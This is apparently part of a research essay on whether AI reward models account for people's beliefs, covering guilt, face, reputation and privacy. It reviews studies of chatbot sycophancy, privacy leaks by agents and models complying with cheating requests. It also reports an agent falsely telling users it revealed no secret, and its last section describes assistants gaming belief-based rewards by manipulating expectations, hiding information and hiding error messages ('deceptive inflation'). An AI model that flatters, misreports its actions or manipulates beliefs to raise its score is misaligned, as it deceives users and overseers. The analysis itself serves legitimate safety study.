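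The same equations could be fitted to real contestants if each played both an anonymous and a public version for similar stakes. The anonymous choices would show a contestant's private motives, and any change in public would show how much reputation affects his choices. To separate how much he cares about his reputation from how closely he thinks people are watching, researchers would still have to ask him what he thinks those people will conclude.

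## What do language models trained on human ratings learn about guilt, face and esteem?

The programs that infer guilt or a concern for reputation from people's choices start with a list of motives that researchers wrote. The reward models that developers use to train chatbots have no such list. They score a text, usually a user's message followed by a possible reply.

A reward model that reads text can receive information about other people's beliefs that an outcome-based reward lacks. For example, a user who asks a chatbot how much to tip can mention that the driver expects $10. It remains uncertain whether training makes the model's score respond correctly to that information.

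Training compares replies to the same message, so it depends on the gap between their scores. Measured in Tipper's utilities, advice to tip $10 should score 5 less than advice to tip $5 if the driver expects $5, and 2.5 more if he expects $10. Changing the stated expectation should therefore change the gap by 7.5. The gap can't change under an outcome-based model, but under a model that takes text as input it can change by any amount, including in the wrong direction.

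Ordinary training data may not teach a model how much expectations should matter. Few pairs of messages differ only in what somebody expects, so a model can fit the ratings well while mostly ignoring expectations. Often the message doesn't mention them, and raters have to guess. If one rater imagines a driver who expects $5 and another imagines one who expects $10, the model learns from a mixture, as it did with the pooled taxi rides. Raters are also judging advice about somebody else's ride, so their scores reflect what they like to read, which may differ from what the passenger would want.

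### Politeness as a preference about beliefs

Suppose a friend has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. In 2020 Erica Yoon and three colleagues published a mathematical theory of what people say in such situations. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied it to chatbots. The speaker's utility is

ω_inf × (informational term) + ω_soc × (social term) + ω_pre × (presentational term)

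where each ω (omega) is a weight. All three terms depend on what the listener will believe:

- The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the speaker's true opinion.
- The social term is the number of stars, from 1 to 5, that the listener will think the speaker would give the cake.
- The presentational term is higher the more the listener believes that the speaker strikes a particular balance between informing and being kind. The speaker chooses this balance, φ, which runs from 0 (wanting to seem purely kind) to 1 (wanting to seem purely informative).

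The presentational term is an image concern in the sense used earlier. To see how the other two terms work, suppose the speaker thinks the cake deserves one star. The listener's beliefs below are invented.

| Remark | Listener's probability that the speaker would give one star | Stars she infers on average | Utility if the weights are 0.8 on information, 0.2 on kindness | Utility if both are 0.5 | Utility if they are 0.2 and 0.8 |
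|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 90% | 1.1 | **0.14** | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "Not amazing" | 35% | 2.2 | −0.40 | **0.58** | 1.55 |
| "Good" | 2% | 3.9 | −2.35 | −0.01 | **2.34** |

The vague remark is best only for someone who cares about both goals. Yoon and colleagues found that people trying to be both informative and kind do use more indirect remarks about bad work. Presentation also mattered, with an estimated weight of 0.62 for people told to be informative, 0.44 for people told to be kind and 0.54 for people told to be both.

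Murthy and colleagues gave versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT current in early 2025 the same kinds of situation, with eight possible remarks to choose from, and inferred the weights from their answers. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, so their remarks were more like those of a speaker who wants to seem informative. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the models' answers more than they changed people's.

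When instructed to make someone feel good, all three families of model had a high presentational weight, a low φ, and low weights on both information and kindness. This pattern describes a speaker who mainly wants to seem kind. Murthy and colleagues suggest that it is a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, but they have not yet tested this on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

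### How the weights change during training

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, during preference training. They used two sets of ratings and two training methods, which made eight combinations. HH-RLHF contains human ratings of how helpful and harmless replies are, while UltraFeedback contains synthetic ratings that emphasise following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. The first training method, PPO, trains a language model to get high scores from a separate reward model. The second, DPO, adjusts the language model directly to fit comparisons between replies.

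As one would expect, training on UltraFeedback led models to put more weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led them to put more weight on kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the ratings or method. Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did, whichever ratings they learned from.

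Under PPO, φ ended near 0.7 in all four combinations. Under DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1, while Llama's stayed more balanced. The reward model used for PPO was trained on parts of both sets of ratings, which might be why the combinations ended with similar values of φ under PPO.

Murthy and colleagues cite 2026 work by Brian Christian and others, who found something similar in reward models and traced the models' value biases to the pretrained language models they were built on. If this extends to politeness, a reward model's scores for tact partly reflect the text it was trained on before it was trained on any ratings.

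These weights summarise which remarks a model chose. They don't show that the model was working out what the listener would believe, because the listener's beliefs are part of the theory that the researchers fitted. A model that had only learned the habit of calling bad cakes "not amazing" would get the same weights. A test could separate the two by stating that the baker already knows exactly what the speaker thinks. No remark could then change her estimate, so the informational and social terms would no longer favour any remark over another. A speaker who follows the theory would choose on presentation alone, but a model with only the habit would choose the same remarks as before.

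### Chatbots and the user's self-image

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of what it calls social sycophancy, where a chatbot goes too far in preserving the user's face. A user asks whether he is wrong to pretend to his girlfriend that he is broke. GPT-4o replies that he isn't, and that he seems to have a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

They take the term "face" from Goffman but define it as a person's desired self-image, rather than the standing that other people grant. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which looks at relationship advice, defines it similarly. The relevant belief is therefore the user's belief about himself. GPT-4o's reply supports that belief, whereas a guilt-averse adviser would worry about his girlfriend's false belief about his money.

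Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time.

| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 88% | 60% |

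The gap was about as large for 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models were 46 percentage points more likely than people to preserve the writer's face.

A model might side with these writers because its moral standards differ from those of Reddit users. To check, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people they were not in the wrong 48 per cent of the time. The figure was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, and found that it did this less often.

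Flattery may not explain all of the 48 per cent. People who tell their own side of a quarrel tend to leave out the worst parts, so a reader who sees one version at a time might reasonably side with both people. Still, Claude and Gemini read the same retellings and rarely sided with both.

### Do ratings reward face-saving replies?

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the cause in preference training data. They compared the replies that raters preferred with the ones they rejected, for 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets and for 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

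| | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, but the differences in framing are not. Raters therefore slightly favoured replies with some face-saving. If the two replies in a pair are independent, a validating reply to a request for advice beats one that doesn't validate about 55 per cent of the time, which is a gap in score of about 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula. A small gap can still have a large effect, because training pushes a system towards whichever reply scores higher, however narrowly. The preferred replies may also have been better in other ways, such as being more thorough, so raters weren't necessarily rewarding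 the validation itself.

The models' readiness to accept the user's framing needs some other explanation, since raters didn't favour it.

Cheng and colleagues provided better evidence that preferences can control this behaviour by training Llama-3-8B on comparisons that favoured validation only where people had validated the user. Before training, the model validated users 59 points more often than people did on requests for advice. Afterwards, it did so 12 points less often than people.

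### A preference about beliefs or a habit of pleasing raters?

A reward model could favour validating replies because it represents the user's self-image and scores replies by their effect on it. It could instead have learned that certain phrases, such as "it's understandable that you feel that way", tend to win comparisons. Either mechanism would produce the results so far.

Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the messages in the third person, so that the user was no longer asking about himself. This partly tests whether models validate users to protect their self-image, since a model doing that would then have less reason to validate. On posts whose writers were in the wrong, GPT-4o's validation rate fell from 76 points above the human rate to 32. But its rate of accepting the writer's framing rose slightly, from 34 points above the human rate to 41. Llama-3-8B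 still cleared both sides of a conflict 64 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent.

So only some of the behaviour depends on whose conduct is in question. Even that part might be due to wording, because reassuring phrases fit more naturally into a reply addressed to "you".

*The Moral Cost of Agreement* studied whether models shift their moral ratings towards those that users state. Strongly positive prompting had little effect, or even pushed the ratings the other way. This asymmetry is a reason to doubt that models simply agree with whatever a user says. A uniform habit of agreeing would not produce it, though a habit learned from uneven data could.

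The rater is also not always the person whose face is at stake. A person who rates replies to her own messages may prefer the one that makes her feel better about herself. UltraFeedback's ratings are synthetic, so no rater's self-image was involved. Cheng and colleagues pooled this dataset with two others, and the pooled figures can't show whether validating replies were preferred for the same reason in each dataset.

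A more direct test would keep the story the same and vary what the user believes about himself. One version might end with "I think I've been a good partner" and another with "I know I behaved badly". Blunt criticism threatens the first user's self-image much more than the second's, so a reward model that gives weight to face should penalise it more in the first case. A test for esteem would need the user to say who else will read the reply, because a preference for validating the user in private doesn't show how much weight the model gives to an audience's opinion.

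### Language models in trust and dictator games

Guilt should be easier to test, since a researcher can write any expectation into the instructions for a game. Most studies have measured generosity instead. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to divide a pot of money with another player who couldn't affect the result. Most tended to offer close to half, while Gemma 3 kept everything.

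Cook and colleagues explained the offers with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which depends only on the amounts. In their version, an even split is best if the dislike of being ahead has a weight above 0.5. The estimated weight was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models, which is higher than is typical of people, but only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The formula doesn't capture the effect of the prompt's framing, though. With the same amounts at stake, Llama 4 Scout recommended giving away about 1 per cent when prompted to advise the player dividing the money, but offered about 45 per cent when prompted to act as that player. Rewording the task to look like a currency exchange also made the models more selfish.

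One explanation Cook and colleagues consider is that training models to satisfy users favours answers that look fair. They cite a 2024 study by Aadesh Salecha and others, in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that it was being assessed. This resembles concern for one's image, but the models could also draw on research about these games. Phi 4 justified one offer by citing research on which offers people commonly accept, although the other player in this game could not punish a low offer.

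Other recent studies also find that models are often generous:

- *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people do in the dictator game.
- Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff.
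- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the emotion in the prompt and found that reasoning models gave more when it was sadness.

Some studies deal more directly with beliefs. The 2025 version of Lu and colleagues' paper asked models to state their beliefs along with their choices in a trust game. As with human trustees, false consensus means this design can't show whether the beliefs influenced the choices. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measured how trustworthy models expect a partner to be, and found that GPT-4.1's expectations were close to people's. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) included a trust game that stated the probability, 0.1 or 0.9, that the partner would repay. But both of these papers concern beliefs that matter to a truster deciding whether to take a risk. The model is also the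 truster in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), where it decides how much of its $10 to send.

Testing for guilt aversion in the trustee means changing what the truster expects while keeping everything else the same. The experiments described here vary the role, stakes, wording or mood. We found no study of language models that varies the partner's stated expectation, although one may exist. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that models have a higher "guilt parameter" than people, but "guilt" there, as in the Utility Bayesian Model, means only a dislike of being ahead of the other player.

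Such a test would need a control. If a prompt mentions that the driver expects $10, a model may answer "$10" because that is the only number in the prompt. A second prompt could mention $10 as something other than an expectation, such as the amount of a recent parking fine. A chatbot's generosity is only indirect evidence about its reward model, because much of the chatbot's behaviour comes from its earlier training on text. Researchers could therefore give the same prompts to a reward model and compare its scores for the two tips.

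### What the raters themselves believe

Apart from guilt and face, ratings also depend on what raters believe about a system's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a self-driving car that can take a fast route along a cliff or a slower, safer one. The route a rater should prefer depends on how well the car will drive.

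In their simplest example, the safe option is worth 0, and the risky option leads to a second decision where the right move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. A rater who thinks the car will choose correctly with probability w values the risky option at 10w − 10(1 − w), or 20w − 10. She prefers the risky option if w = 0.8, which makes it worth 6, but not if w = 0.3, which makes it worth −4. If she is too optimistic, the car learns to take a risk it can't handle.

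Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real ratings. Before rating, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same path, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 participants after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and made the groups equal in size.

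Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is more likely to have the stronger preference for caution, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings could be different.

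Dandekar and colleagues gave raters different beliefs about how often an agent would move at random in a simulated grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, ratings based on the belief that it had perfect control led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for ratings based on the belief that it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the first belief led to an average return of −8.5 and the second to −7.4. Accurate beliefs generally gave the best results, though not in every case.

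These raters resemble Tipper, because their preference between the same two options reverses when a belief changes. But they want the car to arrive safely, and they care about the belief only because it helps them judge which clip will achieve that. This difference matters when the belief is false. A developer should correct a rater who is wrong about the car, or allow for her mistake. But if a driver wrongly expects $10, Tipper still feels guilty about giving him $5, so a reward model that ignored that expectation would misrepresent her preference.

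Raters can also be wrong about what an AI system has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and raters who thought it had succeeded rewarded it. Lang and Forré propose interpreting a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened rather than what actually happened.

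In their theory, a rater scores an event by adding up the values of its features. Suppose grasping the ball is worth g to her and having the hand near it is worth n. She gives 11 to a video in which the hand only appears to grasp the ball. A learner that uses what really happened but leaves out her belief would infer that n = 11 and train the robot to hover near the ball. If the learner instead accounts for her belief that she saw a grasp, it can infer only that g + n = 11. If she also gives 1 to a video in which the hand is clearly near the ball but not holding it, then n = 1 and g = 10. The behaviour in the first video was therefore worth 1, because the hand was only near the ball.

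Without the second video, g = 0 and n = 11 would fit her rating as well as g = 11 and n = 0. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the videos cover enough combinations of features. Their work is theoretical, and since nobody has a list of the features real raters use, they suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of large AI models.

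The same method could help with preferences about other people's beliefs, provided it treats those beliefs as features of the situation. A rater might read a message from someone who wants to cancel dinner, assume that the host has been cooking all day, and mark down a reply that recommends cancelling. If the host had actually forgotten about the dinner, the rating would be a poor guide to what this guest should do, but good evidence of how the rater thinks a guest should treat a host who is looking forward to the evening. To use the rating that way, the learner would need a record of what the rater thought the host expected.

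## What does an AI system get wrong when its target ignores others' beliefs?

Nora has told her colleague Omar that she will come to his choir's concert on Friday evening. The concert is free, the hall never fills up, and Omar will sing whether or not she is there. On Friday afternoon, the AI assistant that runs her calendar predicts that she would enjoy an evening at home more, so it messages Omar that she isn't coming. Omar had been counting on her, and he now considers her less reliable.

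### Scoring the cancellation

Suppose an evening at home is worth $8 more to Nora than the concert. An assistant that scores only outcomes gives cancelling a score of +8. To include Omar's beliefs, suppose guilt reduces the value of cancelling to Nora by $10 times the probability he put on her coming, and a worse reputation with him reduces it by $20 times the fall in his estimate of how likely she is to keep her word. The second column shows the result if she had told him she would try to come but he shouldn't rely on it.

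| | Omar is 90% sure she will come | Omar is 20% sure she will come |
|---|---|---|
| Evening at home instead of the concert | +8 | +8 |
| Guilt | −9 | −2 |
| Omar's estimate of her reliability (falls by 30 points or 5 points) | −6 | −1 |
| Total | **−7** | **+5** |

The outcome-based score is higher for cancelling in both cases, which is correct in the second case but wrong in the first. The assistant already knew exactly how much Nora would enjoy her evening, so better predictions of her enjoyment would not have prevented the error.

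Simple guilt, strictly defined, would be zero in both columns because Omar's material payoff doesn't fall short of what he expected. The table uses a broader kind of guilt, which matches the behavior of the participants in Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval's experiment who responded even to a bystander's expectations.

An assistant that looked further ahead might count part of the $6 if Omar's lower opinion made him less willing to do Nora favours, but it would still miss the rest of the $6 and all of the guilt.

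The omission also affects how the assistant cancels. Suppose it truthfully explains that Nora's daughter has been ill all week, and Omar's estimate of Nora's reliability then falls by only 5 points. The total rises from −7 to −2. Nora would still rather go, but if she has to cancel, the explanation is worth $5 to her. The outcome-based score is +8 with or without the explanation. However, Nora may have wanted to keep her daughter's illness private.

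### Broken expectations, lost face and unwanted disclosure

Omar is disappointed because the assistant's act broke an expectation he already had. Lost face and unwanted disclosure depend instead on what people learn from the act.

As an example of lost face, suppose the assistant finds a mistake in a budget that another colleague, Priya, prepared. It can tell her privately or post a correction in the team's channel. Either way the budget gets corrected, but a post in the channel also shows a dozen people that Priya made a mistake, and they may think Nora enjoys pointing it out. An outcome-based score would be the same for both messages. A rule to make every correction privately wouldn't be a good substitute, because colleagues who have already copied the wrong figure need to know. The assistant has to consider who has seen the mistake and who would learn of it only from the correction.

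Disclosure can be unwelcome even when it doesn't make anyone look bad. Nora might prefer that Omar not know her child is sick, even if he would think no worse of her for it.

### Privacy as a preference about what an audience infers

*Perception Games and Privacy* (Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2014) models privacy as a preference about what an observer concludes. A person has a private trait, such as a political view, and chooses an action. An observer sees the action and updates their belief about the trait, but does nothing else. The person's utility depends on the trait, the action and the observer's belief.

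In their example, Alice holds one of two political views and can read one of two blogs. Reading the blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her, and reading the other is worth 0. She loses 1 if the observer becomes certain of her views and loses nothing if the observer learns nothing about them.

There are three equilibria. In one, Alice always reads the blog that matches her views, which reveals them to the observer, so her utility is 1 − 1 = 0. In each of the other two, she reads a particular blog whatever her views, and the observer learns nothing. Her utility is then 1 if that blog matches her views and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't match, she would gain 1 by switching to the blog she prefers but lose 1 in privacy. If nobody could see what she read, she would read her preferred blog and get 1 every time.

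Gradwohl and Smorodinsky define two kinds of privacy concern. An anonymity-seeking person most wants the observer's belief to stay the same. An identification-averse person most wants to avoid the observer becoming certain of the truth. Someone hiding from a stalker is identification-averse and may be glad if the stalker wrongly concludes that she has moved to another city. Neither kind of person necessarily wants to be admired, whereas in most models of esteem everyone wants observers to think they have the same good quality.

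Alice may care about exposure for its own sake, or she may worry about a future employer whose politics she can't predict. In the second case, she cares about outcomes, but nobody could list them in advance, so it is more practical to include the observer's belief directly in her utility.

The model also explains why people who act openly may still care about privacy. Suppose being labelled as holding either view, rightly or wrongly, lowers Alice's utility by 2. If all readers felt as she does, they could settle on one blog and reveal nothing. But if nearly all readers don't mind being watched and read the blog they prefer, either choice will label her. Her utility is 1 − 2 = −1 from reading her preferred blog and 0 − 2 = −2 from reading the other, so she reads her preferred blog, just like the readers who don't care. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky call this a "tyranny of the majority". A learner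 that saw only what people read would conclude that Alice doesn't mind being watched, and an assistant trained on that conclusion would have no reason to keep her reading history private.

### Do AI agents share information appropriately?

Most current privacy tests rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the social setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists what matters under this theory: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The list omits what the recipient already believes, which determines how much they learn.

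*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asked for an agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a confidential background check and included it. The agents completed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, but the share in which they disclosed something they should have withheld ranged from 32.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software).

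These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage over-sharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The differences between types of information are more useful. On average, agents leaked 17 per cent of the credit card details they should have protected and 29 per cent of the social security numbers, but 77 per cent of the booking details and 85 per cent of the personal preferences. Sharing a credit card number is unsafe with almost any recipient, so an agent can protect it by learning that such numbers are sensitive, whereas whether to mention someone's preferences depends on who will read the message.

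Audience size matters too. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models details of an employee's private circumstances and had them answer a colleague's question on the employee's behalf. In one version only that colleague would see the answer, and in the other the whole group chat would. Both versions included a note about who should not receive the sensitive information.

| Model | Leaks when one person reads the answer | Leaks when the group reads it |
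|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 61% |

Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of tracking who knows what. An assistant deciding whether to correct Priya in the channel would face the same difficulty.

Agents also reveal information without stating it. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) told browser agents not to reveal the user's personal details to any website. An agent might read on one site that the user belonged to a trade union, then register the user for an event on another site, either through the union or by choosing "Continue without an organization". Agents that had seen the membership record chose the union 90 per cent of the time. Across 20 kinds of secret, agents made the revealing choice in 61 per cent of the sessions in which they knew the secret.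 The second website learns about the user the way the observer learns about Alice, by seeing which option was chosen. Telling agents not to reveal personal details evidently doesn't make them consider what websites can infer from their choices.

Many tasks require agents to pass on personal information, so they can't solve the problem by saying as little as possible. *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore scores agents both on sharing what the task requires and on withholding the rest.

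None of these tests shows that the agents' training targets caused the leaks. An agent might value privacy correctly but lose track of who is in the conversation. The leaks do show that agents that are good at completing tasks can still be bad at managing what other people learn.

### When a machine acts for a person

People may judge an act differently when a machine carries it out. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate 11 ways of dividing £10 with a stranger, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half were told that a person had chosen the division, and half that the person had left the decision to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would approve of.

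Both groups rated an equal split as most appropriate. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when the model chose them. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower, and an equal split isn't greedy, so people may disapprove of delegating the decision at all. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged whether it was appropriate to reject an offer, which would leave both sides with nothing. They were more accepting of rejection when a language model had made the offer, but the difference was statistically significant only for offers of more than half the money. They didn't mind a language model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

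If Omar thinks the same way, he will judge Nora more harshly for letting an assistant cancel than for cancelling herself, and the $6 in the table is too low. An outcome-based score would be the same whoever sent the message.

Delegation also changes what people ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported their own rolls, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

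| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without asking for it, which makes it easier to avoid seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. That would be a concern about image, including self-image. But the researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments don't establish that reduced guilt or shame was responsible.

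People who wrote instructions in ordinary language for the same task asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people to, but the machines complied more often. Across this task and one about declaring taxable income, the four language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent of requests for full cheating. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent, although they were paid to comply. A human assistant's scruples can limit how much an employer cheats, and these models provided much less of that check. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

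### Do people feel guilty towards machines?

In 2016, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch published *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that whether people feel such guilt depends on where they live. They compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier experiment in the United States. In their trust game, the second player could either share, so that each player got 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

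| Second players | Shared with a human | Shared with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The difference in Japan is not statistically significant. People who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI, in this game or a prisoner's dilemma, then rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Ratings averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues had made no prediction about emotions, so this comparison is exploratory.

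The American players may not care about disappointing a machine, or they may think a machine has no expectations to disappoint. Simple guilt gives even a guilt-prone player no reason to share with an AI he thinks expects nothing, so the low rate of sharing doesn't show which explanation is right.

People also seem less likely to keep promises to machines. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before playing a prisoner's dilemma. They more often broke agreements to cooperate when the partner was a language model than when it was a human. When the model was instructed to be fair while slightly favouring itself, people cooperated with it about as often as with humans but still broke more promises to it.

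### What a learner would conclude from these choices

A developer might train a reward model on how people treat chatbots, or on the instructions they give AI agents. The percentages above show how wrong the model could be as a result. The last column gives the score difference that the Bradley–Terry formula would assign.

| Choices in the training data | Considerate or honest choices | Score relative to the selfish choice |
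|---|---|---|
| Americans with a human partner | 75% | +1.1 |
| Americans with an AI partner | 34% | −0.7 |
| Japanese with a human partner | 66% | +0.7 |
| Japanese with an AI partner | 56% | +0.2 |
| People reporting their own die rolls | 95% | +2.9 |
| People setting a machine's dial | 15% | −1.7 |

A model trained on Americans playing against AI would score taking the money higher than sharing it. If an assistant used that score to advise an American playing against a person, its advice would usually be wrong. Data from the dial would make people appear to prefer cheating, although nearly all of them are honest when they have to report the number themselves.

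A developer could reduce the error by recording whether the other party was a person and whether the user acted directly. But a model can't learn how people treat one another from data that only show how they deal with machines. Other data could instead exaggerate how much people care about others, because people may try to look considerate when they know that a company will read their answers.

### Would ordinary feedback correct the errors?

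If the assistant embarrasses Nora, she can give it a bad rating, and enough bad ratings should teach it to keep her appointments. This works when she knows what Omar expected, as she does here because she made the promise herself. She may well object as soon as she sees that the assistant has cancelled.

But assistants increasingly write the messages that create expectations. If the assistant had told Omar that Nora was looking forward to the concert, she might not know how firmly he was counting on her. Suppose she rates the cancellation +8 when she doesn't find out that he minded and −7 when she does. Her average rating is negative only if she finds out more than about 53 per cent of the time. If she finds out less often than that, her feedback trains the assistant to keep cancelling.

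She may not find out from Omar. Goffman observed that people protect one another's face, so Omar may well reply that it's no problem. Priya may thank the assistant for its correction in front of everyone. A system that treated these replies as feedback would count both acts as successes.

Unwanted disclosures are even harder to notice, because an observer can draw a conclusion without telling anyone. A rater who reads only the agent's final message may also miss the leak and reward it. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5 per cent of the sessions in which an agent revealed a secret, its final message told the user it had revealed none.

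Raters would do better if they could see who received each message, what the recipients already knew, and what the assistant had told the other person. They could then judge that Omar had good reason to expect Nora, even if he never complained. They would still be guessing about his beliefs, but a rater who saw only the free evening in Nora's calendar would have no basis for a guess.

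## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for what people believe?

Adding Omar's beliefs to the score stops Nora's assistant from ignoring them, but it also gives the assistant a new way to raise the score. Suppose he expects a payoff of e and gets x, which is less. Under simple guilt, the loss is

θ × (e − x)

Raising x by a dollar and lowering e by a dollar reduce this loss equally. Treating someone a dollar better usually costs a dollar, but lowering his expectations by that much may take only a message.

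Cancelling the concert scored −7 when Omar was 90 per cent sure that Nora would come, and +5 when he was 20 per cent sure. An assistant trying to keep her Friday free could write to Omar on Wednesday that she is terribly busy and he shouldn't count on her, and then cancel. The warning might make her seem less reliable. But if a full loss of his trust costs $20, cancelling still scores higher than going unless the warning lowers his estimate of her reliability by more than 25 percentage points.

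If Nora really were unsure about Friday, the same message would be considerate, because he could invite someone else, but it would get the same score either way.

### A party and a second exam date

Nielsen and Sebald (2016), in *Simple Unawareness in Dynamic Psychological Games*, give these payoffs for their story of Ann, who can skip Bob's birthday party without guilt as long as he doesn't know that she could take her exam later:

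| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| No party, Ann takes the first exam | 4 | 2 |
| Party, Ann comes and takes the later exam | 2 | 3 |
| Party, Ann stays away and takes the first exam | 4 | 1 |

If Bob knows about the later exam, he holds the party only if he thinks Ann is at least 50 per cent likely to come. He then expects a payoff of at least 2, and would get at least 1 less than that if Ann stayed away. With θ above 2, she would lose more than 2 to guilt, so she comes and ends up with 2. If Bob doesn't know about the exam, he holds no party and Ann ends up with 4. By not telling him, she gains 2 and leaves Bob 1 worse off.

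Ann has a reason to hide the later exam from Bob only because of guilt. If she were selfish, she would take the first exam whatever Bob knew. An assistant rewarded according to Ann's utility would have the same reason to leave the later date out of its messages to Bob.

### Esteem that is deserved or arranged

Nora's assistant can improve her reputation by helping her keep more appointments or by blaming the missed ones on a software fault. If the assistant is rewarded for people's good opinion of her, it gets the same reward either way, as long as they believe the excuse.

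*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar problem in training from human ratings. When raters see only part of what happened, training favours whatever looks best to them. In one example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and a user who sees no error thinks there is a 70 per cent chance it worked. Hiding a failure then scores 7, and reporting it scores 0.

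Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system sacrifices some actual performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with logs to show that it did the work. They prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, and training leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

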